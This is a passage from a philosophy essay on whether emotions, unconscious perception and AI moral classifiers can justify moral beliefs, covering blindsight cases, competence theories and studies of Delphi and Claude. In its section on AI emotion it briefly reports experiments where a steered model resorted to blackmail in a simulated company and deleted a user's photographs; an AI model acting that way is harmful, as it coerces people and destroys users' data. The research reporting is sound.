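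Tim\* sounds stranger than he is. Some people do feel anger when others mistreat them but have learned to read it as a sign that they are oversensitive. Such a person has what Carter calls generative emotional skill, the ability to respond to values with the right emotions. She lacks doxastic emotional skill, the ability to get from those emotions to true beliefs. Carter's condition is in substance:

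*S's emotion gives her prima facie justification for a foundational belief about value if and only if the emotion comes from her competence at producing fitting emotions, and the belief comes from her competence at forming beliefs from such emotions.*

Carter adopts Sosa's terminology, in which a full competence requires a skill and also being in the proper shape and situation to use it. A good driver who has taken a hallucinogen or is on an icy road keeps her skill but lacks the full competence. Carter can use this distinction to deal with moods. A just woman with a bad hangover still has her skill, but she is in no shape to use it, so her indignation does not justify any belief.

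One could object that doxastic skill is hardly a skill if all it takes is believing what one feels. Carter answers with an example from Greco. A footballer who taps in a brilliant pass deserves credit for the goal even though it took little effort, while a player who isn't looking when the ball bounces in off his head does not. Similarly, believing one's emotions can be skilful even when it is easy, as it can be for someone whose emotions nearly always fit. Amina's emotions are less accurate, so she needs more skill at the second step, and Hutton's warnings are a plausible account of what that skill could be.

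Carter first says that a performance is "apt" if it succeeds because of the person's competence. On that definition, an apt emotion always fits, and someone who takes it at face value will always believe something true. But he also says that justified beliefs can be false, because competent people sometimes fail. He therefore needs the weaker requirement that the emotion come from a competence, whether or not it fits. In the case of the unread message, this gives the natural verdict that Anna's guilt justifies her belief, because it comes from her usual sensitivity to broken promises, even though her friend has released her.

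Carter also has to avoid the objection he made to Pelser, that too few people would have justified beliefs. He replies that the two skills are much more common than full virtue, and he compares them with understanding, which is demanding even though most people understand many things. The comparison shows that a demanding state can be common, but it gives no reason to think that emotional skill is common, so it will not persuade someone who believes that most people's indignation is unreliable.

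### What a dog behaviourist has learned

Harrison builds on Carter's account, but she thinks he leaves open how widely to assess a person's competence. She imagines a dog behaviourist who is excellent at fearing the right dogs. Outside work, the behaviourist fears harmless things and not dangerous ones, and her shame, joy and admiration hardly ever fit. Harrison asks whether the behaviourist has the competence she needs when she meets an aggressive dog and feels afraid.

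If we assess all her emotions together, she lacks the competence. Harrison finds this implausible, because how well she judges what is shameful seems irrelevant to whether her belief about the dog is justified. A woman with sharp eyes and poor hearing can still form justified beliefs by sight. If we assess her fear as a whole, she also lacks the competence, because she is wrong about most dangers. She has it only if we assess her fear of dogs by itself, and Harrison thinks this is the right result.

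Harrison assesses competences this narrowly because people acquire them narrowly. Ronald de Sousa proposed that children learn what an emotion is for by associating their instinctive reactions with typical situations, and Harrison extends this to adults. Over years with dogs, the behaviourist has learned to feel fear at the particular postures and movements that precede an attack, much as a practised taster learns to recognise a merlot, but she has learned nothing from that practice about what is shameful.

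Harrison finds support in work by Seth Pollak and colleagues, who showed children faces in which an emotion gradually formed. Children who had been physically abused recognised anger earlier than other children and from fewer cues, but they were no better at recognising other emotions. This is evidence that learning can be narrow. It is less direct evidence about whether emotions justify beliefs, since the researchers tested how well the children read faces, not whether their own fear was fitting. Harrison's suggestion that the children had also learned to fear what was dangerous is reasonable, but it goes beyond the result.

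Her account of justification has two conditions. The person must have the emotion because she has learned, through her emotions, that things of this kind have the value in question, and she must base her belief on the emotion. The first condition separates the observant interviewer from the biased one. If the observant interviewer's suspicion comes from long experience of dishonest people, it justifies her belief, even though she can't say what she noticed. The biased interviewer's suspicion fails the condition because it comes from false beliefs about women.

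On this account, a person can also be justified in some moral emotions but not in others. Harrison describes a man from a racial minority whose colleagues keep mispronouncing his name. He has learned to recognise this as disrespect for his culture, and his indignation justifies his belief that it is offensive. But he feels guilty when he corrects people, because he has absorbed false beliefs about what he may ask of them. His guilt doesn't justify believing that he was wrong to speak up. On a theory that assessed his emotions as a whole, they might be too unreliable to justify either belief.

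#### Whether learning explains the difference

Ben's case is a problem for the idea that learning itself is what matters. He acquired his guilt through years of repetition, in a particular kind of situation, from people who reacted to every pleasure with horror. Psychologically, this looks much like the behaviourist's training. Harrison can say that Ben never learned that pleasure is wrong, because nobody can learn what is false. But then the difference between them is that her training made her fear accurate, while his made his guilt inaccurate. Reliability therefore distinguishes the two cases, and learning explains only how the reliable emotions came to belong to the person.

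That is still useful, because it handles Tim's case, the hardest for a reliabilist. Even if a surgeon replaced his demon with a permanent implant, Tim would not have learned to feel fear at the right things, so his fear would not justify his beliefs. But if justification requires such learning, inborn emotions would not justify beliefs either. Fear of snakes seems to be inborn, but Harrison cites research suggesting that primates are only disposed to learn it easily. This may be true, but it would be odd if a child's justification for believing that a snake is dangerous depended on how that research turned out.

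The learning also needs corrective feedback. Harrison admits that moral emotions get less of it than fear and disgust do, but she thinks that people we respect can provide it. If you laugh at a joke and your mother, whose judgement you trust, tells you it was cruel, you will probably reconsider. But this feedback is only as reliable as the people who give it, and Ben's parents approved of his guilt.

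### What the person must be able to notice

Carter describes his account as externalist. Someone might object that a person can't tell which of her emotions come from skill, and so can't tell which of her beliefs have a secure foundation. Carter replies that this objection applies to every externalist theory. Harrison likewise doesn't require the behaviourist to know what she has learned, or to be able to name the postures she responds to.

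Hutton's account resembles internalism in one respect. A warning can help Amina only if it is accessible to her, by which he means that she is psychologically able to attend to it and withhold belief because of it. A brain scan that revealed her bias would not help her if she never saw it. An emotional dogmatist could treat the warnings on Hutton's list as defeaters.

But the warnings also have to be accurate, and Amina need not be able to tell whether they are. Imagine a twin who feels embarrassed and uncertain just as often and withholds belief just as conscientiously, but whose warnings come at random. Neither woman could discover the difference by reflection. Amina's beliefs are nearly always true, while her twin's are true only 80 per cent of the time, so if reliability requires 90 per cent, only Amina's habit is reliable. Hutton is therefore an externalist about what makes checking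 worthwhile, and the twin's internalist justification is as good as Amina's.

Carter and Hutton also differ over unreliable emotions that a person's checks miss. Suppose Amina has slept badly without realising it, gets indignant at a harmless remark, and notices nothing wrong with her reaction. On Carter's account, she was not in proper shape, so her indignation does not justify her belief that the remark was wrong. A reliabilist who adopts Hutton's model can say that it does, because she formed the belief through a habit that seldom produces false beliefs.

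## Blindsight and detection without feeling: whether conscious experience is needed

Amina's checks on her indignation and the dog behaviourist's belief about a dangerous dog both start from things they feel. Clara has no such feelings, though her beliefs about her own wrongdoing are nearly always true. Whether those beliefs are justified depends partly on whether they need support from conscious experience. Philosophers have mostly debated this question about sight, because some people with brain damage seem to see things without any experience of seeing them.

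### Guessing what one cannot see

Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes experiments that Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues published in 1974 on one such patient, known as DB. They flashed a light in DB's blind area and asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed it was. His eye movements matched its position only weakly. He did much better when they asked him to reach for the target with a finger, especially when the target was large. He could also guess well above chance whether a shape was an X or an O, and whether a line was horizontal or vertical. When Weiskrantz asked him if he knew how well he had done, DB said he "couldn't see a darn thing". Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight.

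Some researchers suspect that such patients see faintly but are reluctant to say so. Silins, in *Blindsight, Blandsight, and Blingsight*, cites a 2011 experiment by Persaud and colleagues that counts against this. They showed another patient, GY, low-contrast images in his sighted field and high-contrast ones in his blind field. He was equally accurate about both, but he reported being aware of 43 per cent of the images on the sighted side and only 3 per cent on the blind side. A general reluctance to claim awareness would have lowered both figures, though GY might have been especially cautious about the side where he was used to seeing nothing.

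Some patients do not fit the standard description. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) repeated the usual findings with a patient called GR, but a further experiment suggested that GR had severely degraded conscious vision. Even DB sometimes had a "feeling" that a shape was smooth or jagged. The philosophical dispute is about a patient who has no experience of the stimulus at all, whether or not DB was one.

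Another patient's responses came closer to an evaluation. P.S. had hemispatial neglect, a disorder in which people fail to notice things on one side. John Marshall and Peter Halligan showed her pictures of pairs of houses, one of which had flames on her neglected side. She said they were the same. But when the researchers asked which house she would rather live in, she picked the one that wasn't burning 9 times out of 11. Someone choosing at random would do at least that well about 3 per cent of the time. The fire seems to have affected her preference without her awareness.

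### A patient who knows her record and one who does not

Real blindsight patients usually guess only when someone asks them to. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a "super-blindsighter", who learns to prompt himself. In later versions of the case, the patient simply finds herself believing, without guessing, that there is an X in her blind field.

Suppose Ines and Vera are both super-blindsighters, and both are right nine times out of ten. Ines has sat through hundreds of trials and heard after each one whether she was right. She can therefore reason that, since she is inclined to say "X" and is usually right, there is probably an X. Both sides of the dispute can accept that this inference justifies her belief. They disagree about whether Vera's belief is justified, since she has no idea how accurate she is, or even that such an ability exists.

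Like Nour's unease, Ines's inclination to say "X" would be right less often if there were fewer cases to detect. If someone tells Ines that the experimenter now rarely shows an X, she can stop trusting that inclination. Vera would not know how to interpret this information.

### Smithies's case for experience

In The Brains Blog's *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, Smithies summarises part of his book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019). He holds that perception justifies beliefs about the external world only if it is conscious, and that its conscious character is what does the justifying. He asks the reader to imagine waking up in hospital after a neuroscientist has secretly implanted a device that registers objects outside the field of vision. A doctor holds some fingers behind your head and asks you to guess how many. To your surprise, you keep getting it right. Smithies thinks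 that you should withhold belief until you learn that your guesses are accurate, and that the same goes for blindsight. He supports this with an argument about real patients:

1. Patients with blindsight form no beliefs about the blind field until they learn that their guesses are accurate.
2. They are not being irrational, since their problem is with sight and not with reasoning.
3. If their unconscious visual information justified such beliefs, withholding them would be less than fully rational.
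4. So the information doesn't justify such beliefs.

Unlike blindsight patients, Vera forms the beliefs anyway. Smithies replies that being disposed to believe something doesn't make it reasonable to believe, and that her beliefs are therefore unjustified too.

Miyazono, in *Book Symposium*, objects that the argument switches between real and imaginary patients. The first two premises rest on observations of real patients, but a real patient may well believe that he is unreliable about his blind field, and this belief would defeat any justification his unconscious vision gave him. The third premise therefore holds only for an imaginary patient who has no such belief, and she might form beliefs as readily as Vera does. The objection seems right, and it resembles Goldman's point that Norman has evidence against being clairvoyant. A real patient's caution doesn't show that his unconscious vision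 gave him no justification in the first place.

Silins also questions the third premise, using the example of a man who agrees to meet one person privately at noon and then agrees to meet another at the same time. The man doesn't notice the conflict, even when he asks himself whether he has one. He may blame himself when both people arrive, because he already had good reason to believe that his appointments conflicted. Silins infers that beliefs can justify a conclusion while they are unconscious, and sees no reason why unconscious perceptions could not do the same. But an access internalist will think it matters that the man could have called both appointments to mind, whereas Vera cannot bring her unconscious vision to mind however hard she tries.

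Silins responds by giving the patient more access. His character Clark Kent reliably judges both that there is an X and that he sees one, so he can identify the source of his belief. Smithies had argued that such a patient only adds more unjustified beliefs. Silins replies that access internalists should not require the belief about one's own perception to be justified in turn, since that would lead to a regress. Clark Kent can then meet an access requirement without any visual experience, but this doesn't help Vera, who has neither access nor experience.

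#### A belief combined with its own disavowal

Smithies's second argument doesn't depend on how patients behave. When an experience makes it seem to you that there is an X, you can tell by introspection that it seems so and work out that you therefore have justification for believing it. Unconscious information gives you no justification for beliefs about that information. If it justified Vera's belief that there is an X, she could be justified in believing "There is an X there, and I have no justification for believing that there is". Smithies thinks nobody could be justified in believing this.

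Berger offers two replies in *Perceptual Consciousness Plays No Epistemic Role*. He discusses TN, a patient who walked down a corridor full of obstacles, avoiding them while claiming to see nothing. The first reply is that TN ought to believe that the obstacles are there, and that in failing to, he blamelessly falls short of an ideal that nobody meets. The second is that unconscious perceptions justify only unconscious beliefs. TN could then be justified in unconsciously believing that there is an obstacle and in consciously believing that he has no justification for this, but not in believing their conjunction. The second reply avoids the odd conjunction, but Berger must then agree with Smithies about Vera, whose beliefs are conscious.

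A reliabilist who accepts defeaters has a simpler answer. If Vera becomes justified in believing that she has no justification, she acquires a defeater and loses the justification she had, so she is never justified in believing both halves at once. Smithies could use a weaker version, in which Vera merely regards it as an open question whether she has any justification. He thinks this is irrational too, but many reliabilists will disagree.

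### Lyons's case against it

Lyons defends the opposite view in *Perception and Basic Beliefs*. In *Precis of perception and basic beliefs*, Lyons (2010) explains that he thinks even a philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that functions as we do but has no conscious experience, could have justified perceptual beliefs. In his view, beliefs with immediate justification have no grounds, in experience or anywhere else. They are justified because they come from a reliable system of the right kind. Such a system must have the kind of natural origin that Norman's clairvoyance seems to lack, and none of its intermediate steps can be conscious beliefs. A perceptual system must also take its inputs from the sense organs, and the person must not have direct voluntary control over those inputs.

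The hospital case doesn't test this view against Smithies's, because a surgeon installed the device and Lyons can therefore agree that the patient isn't justified. Vera's case is also unclear on his account if her beliefs depend on a connection that formed only after her injury. A better test would be a girl who has never had visual experiences but whose eyes and brain have otherwise developed normally, and who has learned to recognise chairs and dogs with her eyes as other children do. Suppose she is three, since by adulthood she would have plenty of evidence of her own accuracy. Lyons would say that she is justified in believing that there is a dog in front of her, and Smithies would say that she isn't. Her belief is much harder to dismiss as a hunch than Vera's.

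Lyons (2020), in *Two dogmas of empirical justification*, also argues that experience isn't suited to justifying beliefs in the way Smithies proposes. He adapts Frank Jackson's example of a woman who sees red for the first time. She has the same colour sensation as anyone else, but she can't tell that the colour is red rather than blue, so the sensation doesn't justify her in believing that it is red. Other people have both the sensation and a second element, some sense that the thing is red. But a super-blindsighter might have only the second element, and most philosophers who base justification on experience wouldn't call her justified. Lyons sees no principled reason why the two elements together should justify a belief that neither justifies alone.

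Smithies could reply by drawing on an answer he gave to a reader who raised the case of people who gain sight after long blindness. He said that things might look chaotic to them at first, and that an experience justifies only what it represents. On this view, if the woman's experience doesn't yet represent anything as red, it doesn't justify the belief that something is. But this answer relies heavily on what the experience represents, and a state can represent something without being conscious. Some internalists go further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification*, Chris Tucker suggests that even people with no visual consciousness could have the seemings on which phenomenal conservatism relies, though Berit Brogaard disagrees.

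Lyons also cites evidence that people shown two photographs can move their eyes to the one containing an animal in about 120 milliseconds, while even the earliest estimates place conscious experience at around 180 milliseconds. He concludes that the belief comes before the experience and so can't be based on it. But a quick eye movement is weak evidence of a belief. Applying the finding to moral emotions would also require further evidence, because Anna's guilt may trouble her for an hour before she concludes that she did wrong.

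### A moral sense that nobody feels

Suppose Clara grew up much as Anna did. Her parents scolded her for breaking promises, she saw how people reacted when she let them down, and she gradually came to respond to such acts. Now, when she lets someone down, her attention keeps returning to what she did, she sleeps badly, and she apologises. All this stops once she makes amends. Other people's cruelty affects her in similar ways, and she sorts wrong acts from permissible ones as well as anyone. This process has the usual causes and effects of guilt and indignation, but she feels neither.

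One could call this unfelt guilt. Berger suggests that unconscious perceptions might also present things forcefully, as experiences do, since TN must in some sense have taken his at face value to walk as he did. A dogmatist might likewise say that Clara's unfelt guilt presents her act as wrong and so justifies her belief. But dogmatism was attractive because it explained justification by how things seem to the person herself. If unfelt force is enough, Dan could be as well justified as Clara, although he is nearly always wrong and nothing seems true to him. Such a view would tie justification neither to truth, as reliabilism does, nor to the person's own perspective, as internalism does.

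Smithies's reasons suggest that he wouldn't prefer Anna's position to Clara's. On The Brains Blog, Jessie Munton asked him about a super-blindsighter who comes to associate a slight feeling with her accurate beliefs. He replied that a feeling of confidence can't justify a belief without inference, because the feeling itself needs justification. If Cowan is right that guilt needs reasons too, then Anna's guilt can't justify her belief without inference either, even though she feels it. A philosopher can therefore think that conscious experience is essential to perceptual justification and still reject emotional dogmatism.

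#### Whether she lacks justification

If Clara knows nothing about her own accuracy, Goldman's general theory implies that her belief is justified. Lyons's theory implies the same, provided that her moral sense counts as a system of the right kind, which her upbringing makes plausible. Smithies's reasoning about Vera implies that Clara's belief is unjustified.

If friends have told Clara that she is nearly always right, she can reason as Ines does, and even Smithies could accept her conclusion. However, the experimenter knew which letter was on the screen without relying on Ines or anyone like her, whereas Clara's friends may recognise wrongdoing through their own guilt and indignation. Her evidence may therefore depend on other people's feelings, even though she has none.

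Lacking feeling could also make Clara less reliable. In another study, Persaud and colleagues asked GY to bet on his answers. He bet high on only 48 per cent of his correct answers about the blind field, which suggests that he couldn't tell his good guesses from his bad ones. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* reports that people's bets also depend on the size of the stakes, so low bets don't reliably show that someone lacks awareness. But if GY really couldn't tell, Clara might also be unable to tell her good judgements from her bad ones. Amina's embarrassment made her beliefs more accurate than her emotions. If nothing ever makes Clara hesitate, her beliefs will be no more accurate than her moral sense. Lyons allows that experience may help people monitor their own thinking in this way. That would make feeling useful for justification but not necessary, since an unfelt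 signal could also make Clara hesitate at the right moments.

#### Whether she lacks understanding or motivation

DB couldn't say how he had guessed the angle of a line. If Clara also can't say what was wrong with an act, she doesn't understand why it was wrong, even if she is justified in believing that it was. But people with feelings can be in the same position, as the observant interviewer is. Lyons describes medical experts who can often tell that a slide is abnormal before they can locate the abnormality at better than chance. Clara may also understand more than the interviewer does. She may see that her friend was stranded at the hospital because he relied on her promise, and recognise the same wrong when a builder takes a deposit and never comes.

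Clara does not know what guilt feels like, just as Jackson's character doesn't know what red looks like before she sees it. How much this matters depends on what moral judgements are. According to neo-sentimentalism, judging that she did wrong would partly be judging that guilt is appropriate. Clara could still make that judgement, as a man blind from birth can judge that a warning light is red, but she would depend on other people for much of her understanding of what she was judging. If wrongness can be explained without mentioning guilt, her ignorance of the feeling may not impair her understanding of wrongness.

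As described, Clara doesn't lack motivation, because her moral sense leads her to apologise and make amends. One might doubt that an unfelt moral sense could do this, since guilt seems to move people largely because it is painful. Suppose, then, that Clara recognises her wrongs but rarely does anything about them. This would be a serious fault in her as a friend, but her beliefs would be no less justified, since whether she apologises has no bearing on whether she did wrong.

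### What theories of emotion leave open

Emotional reliabilism, as a claim about emotional experience, does not settle whether Clara's belief is justified, because her belief does not come from feeling guilt or indignation. This would be true even if those emotions were perfectly reliable in everyone who felt them. Only a general process reliabilism implies that her belief is justified.

One can therefore consistently accept emotional reliabilism and deny that Clara is justified. Comesaña's view, which combines reliability and evidence, gives one reason to do so. Anna bases her belief on her guilt, but Clara has nothing she could identify as her evidence.

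Emotional dogmatism doesn't settle Clara's case either. To conclude that her belief is unjustified, dogmatists have to add that no other source supports it and that an unfelt process can't support it by itself. They may well allow other sources, such as argument, testimony or the rational intuition that Ross and Audi defend. If Clara reasons that she made a promise, that her friend relied on it, and that she broke it merely to watch a film, an internalist can accept that her conclusion is justified, even if she first reached it through her moral sense, as a mathematician may prove a theorem that began as a hunch.

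For this to work, Clara has to hold the belief because of the argument. If she would still believe that she did wrong even if the argument failed, she is basing her belief on her moral sense, despite having a good argument available. She must also be justified in accepting the argument's premises. Clara has ordinary experiences and memories, so she can be justified in believing that she made the promise and broke it. On Smithies's view, a zombie that went through the same steps could not be justified in believing this, because it would have only unconscious representations to rely on. An internalist who accepts that Clara's reasoning justifies her belief therefore doesn't have to accept that the same reasoning would justify the belief of a creature without experiences.

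## An AI system that judges wrongness accurately: justified or merely accurate

A value detector is any person or system that sorts actions correctly by moral value, whether or not it feels anything, so Anna and Clara both count. Clara is imaginary, but researchers have built AI systems that sort actions into right and wrong, and nobody knows whether they feel anything. It is harder to say whether any of these systems is a value detector, because studies of machine moral judgement have measured different things.

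### What three studies scored

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi rates helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad. On examples outside its training data, its answers matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues built Delphi to predict people's judgements and say they do not attempt to prescribe moral truth. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the criticism that presenting Delphi as a future source of moral judgement blurred that distinction.

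In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of advice from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column in The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, though not significantly more nuanced. Some of this may be due to style, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about an earlier comparison between GPT-4 and university students. In another comparison with Appiah, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, the researchers tried to remove differences in style by giving GPT-4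 one of his replies as an example. But even if the styles were identical, the ratings would be evidence of moral truth only if the raters were good judges of it.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written criteria for a good analysis. Earlier tests had scored models' essays about the dilemmas against these criteria. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to list criteria themselves. On 100 cases, the lists by three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' criteria, whereas their essays scored only 68.2 to 71.9 per cent. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality considerably better than their essay scores indicated. But the lists by LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model whose essays scored 53.5 per cent, covered 86.2 per cent of the criteria, more than those by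 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's ability to list relevant considerations therefore seems to reveal little about how well it weighs them, and someone can list every relevant consideration and still reach the wrong verdict.

The best models of late 2026 are more capable than any of these, but testing them raises the same problem. Every available answer key to moral questions depends on somebody's moral judgement, so none of the three studies could directly measure whether a model's answers were true.

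### What a score implies about a single verdict

A system's agreement with people is a good guide to its accuracy only if the people are usually right. Suppose every act is either wrong or permissible, the crowdworkers judge 90 per cent of acts correctly, and a system agrees with them on 92.8 per cent. The system judges 97.2 per cent of acts correctly if it is right in every disagreement, but only 82.8 per cent if the crowdworkers are. People's mistakes also tend to cluster. A system that learned from Radha's elders could agree with them just as often and misjudge nearly every case of a husband beating his wife.

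Even when a detector scores well against the truth, many of its verdicts of "wrong" can be false. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 acts are wrong, and that a detector correctly judges 95 per cent of the wrong acts and 95 per cent of the permissible ones. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent. But it calls 95 of the wrong acts and 45 of the 900 permissible acts wrong, so only 95 of its 140 verdicts of "wrong", or 68 per cent, are true. The table compares this detector with a more cautious one, which catches 80 per cent of the wrong acts and misjudges 1 per cent of the permissible ones, and with a program that calls every act permissible.

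| | Overall accuracy | Verdicts of "wrong" | True verdicts of "wrong" | Wrong acts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right about 95% of each kind | 95% | 140 | 95 (68%) | 5 |
| More cautious detector | 97.1% | 89 | 80 (90%) | 20 |
| Program that calls everything permissible | 90% | 0 | None | 100 |

The program in the last row is 90 per cent accurate although it detects no wrong acts. The cautious detector's verdicts of "wrong" are much more dependable than the first detector's, but it misses four times as many wrong acts.

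Because of the generality problem, a reliabilist has to decide which of these figures to use. Goldman's fraction for the first detector is 0.95 if we count all its verdicts, 0.68 if we count only its verdicts of "wrong", and 0.99 if we count only its verdicts of "permissible". A reliabilist who scores the two kinds of verdict separately can say that the detector is justified in believing that acts are permissible but not in believing that they are wrong. The figures also depend on how common wrongdoing is, as Nour's reliability depended on how common racism was. If half of the 1,000 acts were wrong, 95 per cent of the detector's verdicts of "wrong" would be true.

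A system with a good overall score can also do poorly on particular subjects. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi about 8,000 statements ascribing human rights to various groups, such as that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi failed to agree with 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, but with about 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. The overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent when the statements said that people *should* have the rights, so some of the failures may have concerned facts rather than values.

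### Emotion patterns and reports of feeling

Some accounts make justification depend on feeling, so it matters whether AI systems have feelings. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions and identified a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. They then checked whether the patterns appeared in suitable contexts, for example whether the guilt pattern appeared when a user wrote about forgetting a parent's birthday.

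The patterns also affect what the model does. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model could resort to blackmail in a simulated company. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation and suppressed the one for calm, the rate of blackmail rose from 22 to 72 per cent.

Sofroniew and colleagues call this functional emotion and stress that it does not imply subjective experience. In the birthday example, the guilt is the user's. The patterns reflect whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and by themselves they do not track any one character's feelings, including those of the assistant the model plays. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that evidence of an emotion belonging to the system would require structure that tracks its own history, beyond the emotion concepts it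 learned from human writing. Goldenberg and Gross don't think emotion requires conscious feeling, but they deny that the model has even functional emotions. Fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions, and they see no comparable reorganisation in the model.

Asking a model how it feels is not much help either. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a pattern that earlier researchers had associated with pain to the activity of three language models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The largest model named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Yet a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could tell the pain pattern from one for sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy. The pain pattern also affected the largest model's choices. When it could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp,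 it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with the pain pattern, but in 16 to 29 per cent with the sadness pattern.

The result resembles blindsight, but DB's reports were better evidence about his experience. He could describe what he saw in the rest of his visual field, so researchers had some reason to trust him when he said he saw nothing in the blind part. They have no similar reason to trust a language model's reports about feeling, because those depend heavily on how its developers trained it to talk about itself. Ferrara also trained the two smaller models to report the pain pattern, and they then did so every time on new tasks, but it would be odd to conclude that this training had made them feel pain.

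*Don't Ask* (2026) had eight models rate their own states over ten-turn conversations and compared the ratings with measures of internal activity. The ratings were consistently linked to these measures only for wellbeing, and that link was weak. A model's report that it does or does not feel guilt is therefore poor evidence of whether it does.

### Beliefs and moral truths

An AI system must have beliefs before reliabilists or internalists can call them justified. Ma and Valton (2023) argue in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* that AI systems can have beliefs, because a belief is defined mainly by what it does. To believe something is roughly to be disposed to reason and act as if it were true. On this view, a bank's program can believe that an applicant will probably default, since it refuses her the loan. Ma and Valton suspect that little would be lost by speaking of "belief-like states"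 instead. More might be lost here, because reliabilists and internalists disagree about what justifies beliefs, and it is unclear whether a belief-like state could be justified or merely accurate.

If Delphi does have beliefs, it is also unclear what they are about. Its developers trained it to predict people's judgements, so its answer "it's wrong" might express only a belief that Americans would call the act wrong. An anthropologist can likewise predict a village's moral verdicts without sharing them. On a functional view, what a system's beliefs are about depends partly on how it uses its verdicts. A system that refuses to help with an act because it classifies the act as wrong is treating the act as wrong, not merely predicting disapproval. Other researchers have used Delphi to guide agents in a text-based game away from harmful actions, so the combined system has such a disposition.

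The detector can be accurate about wrongness only if there are moral truths. Mackie argued that nothing is wrong in the sense our moral beliefs assume. If he was right, every belief that an act is wrong is false, and a reliabilist must conclude that neither Anna's guilt nor the detector's verdicts can justify such a belief. A dogmatist could still say that Anna's false belief is justified, at least until she hears a convincing argument for Mackie's view.

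If moral truths depend on people's attitudes, how often a system agrees with people may be close to how often it is right. Suppose an act is wrong in a society if and only if most of its members would condemn it. Delphi's score of 92.8 per cent could then be a fair estimate of its accuracy about wrongness, but only in a society of people like the crowdworkers.

### How the accounts judge the same detector

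Suppose that there are moral truths, that a detector has beliefs and no defeater for them, and that nearly all its verdicts of "wrong" are true, whatever kind of act it is judging. Reliabilist and internalist accounts still differ on whether its beliefs are justified.

| Account | The detector feels nothing | It has fitting emotions and bases its beliefs on them |
|---|---|---|
| General process reliabilism | Justified | Justified |
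| Emotional reliabilism | Leaves the question open | Justified, if basing beliefs on its emotions is reliable |
| Emotional dogmatism | No justification from emotion, though another source is possible | Justified, and would be even if its emotions were unreliable |
| Access internalism | Justified only if it can become aware of some ground, such as an argument | Justified only if it can become aware of the emotion or another ground |
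| Evidentialist reliabilism | Depends on whether the description of the act is evidence it has | Justified, if the emotion's content is evidence it has |
| Agent reliabilism | Justified, if the reliable disposition is stable and integrated with the rest of its thinking | The same |
| Competence accounts of emotion | No justification from emotion, though another source is possible | Justified, if its emotions and beliefs come from the right competence |

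General process reliabilism counts the unfeeling detector's moral beliefs as justified for the same reason that it counts Clara's as justified. But when the detector judges an act from someone's description, Goldman's second clause applies, so its belief about the description must be justified too. A language model's training text also contains a lot about the mistakes language models make. If the detector came to believe that its moral verdicts were among those mistakes, that belief could defeat its justification even if the verdicts were accurate.

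The functional emotions Anthropic describes may not involve the experience that emotional reliabilism requires. A defender of emotional reliabilism could drop that requirement and require only that a pattern of internal activity reliably lead to true beliefs about value. This would be general reliabilism applied to one kind of mechanism, and it would no longer matter whether we called that mechanism an emotion.

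Dogmatists would need to know whether the detector feels anything before they could say whether its beliefs are justified. An internal representation of guilt doesn't make anything seem wrong to the detector, just as understanding the word "guilt" doesn't make a person feel that she has done wrong. If AI systems did have feelings, dogmatists would have to count the beliefs of badly trained ones as justified too, just as they count Ben's.

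For access internalists, a language model's closest equivalent to reflection may be its ability to report and reason about its own states. Ferrara's results suggest that a model can miss a state that strongly affects its behavior. But he also cites work by Jack Lindsey in which some models sometimes detected and named concepts that researchers had injected, so access may differ between models.

The detector's ground might also be an argument. As with Clara, the argument justifies the detector's belief only if the detector holds the belief because of the argument. This is easier to test in a language model than in a person, because researchers can change a premise in the model's written reasoning and see whether the verdict changes. However well the detector did on such a test, Smithies would not accept the argument as a ground if the detector had no conscious experiences.

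The detector has a stronger claim to justification than Norman under Comesaña's evidentialist reliabilism, because it responds to a description of what someone promised and then did. Its belief is justified if that description is part of its evidence and forming verdicts from such descriptions is reliable. But the unfeeling detector has no evidence if evidence must be something the believer is conscious of.

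For agent reliabilism, the main question is how stable the detector's disposition is. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added phrases such as "Feeling joy" to first-person descriptions of acts and asked seven models to rate how acceptable the acts were. Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them, with average shifts of up to 1.21 points on a seven-point scale for one small model. In a test of claims about what people deserve, adding emotion reversed the ranking of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20 per cent of cases. Human raters showed no such systematic shift.

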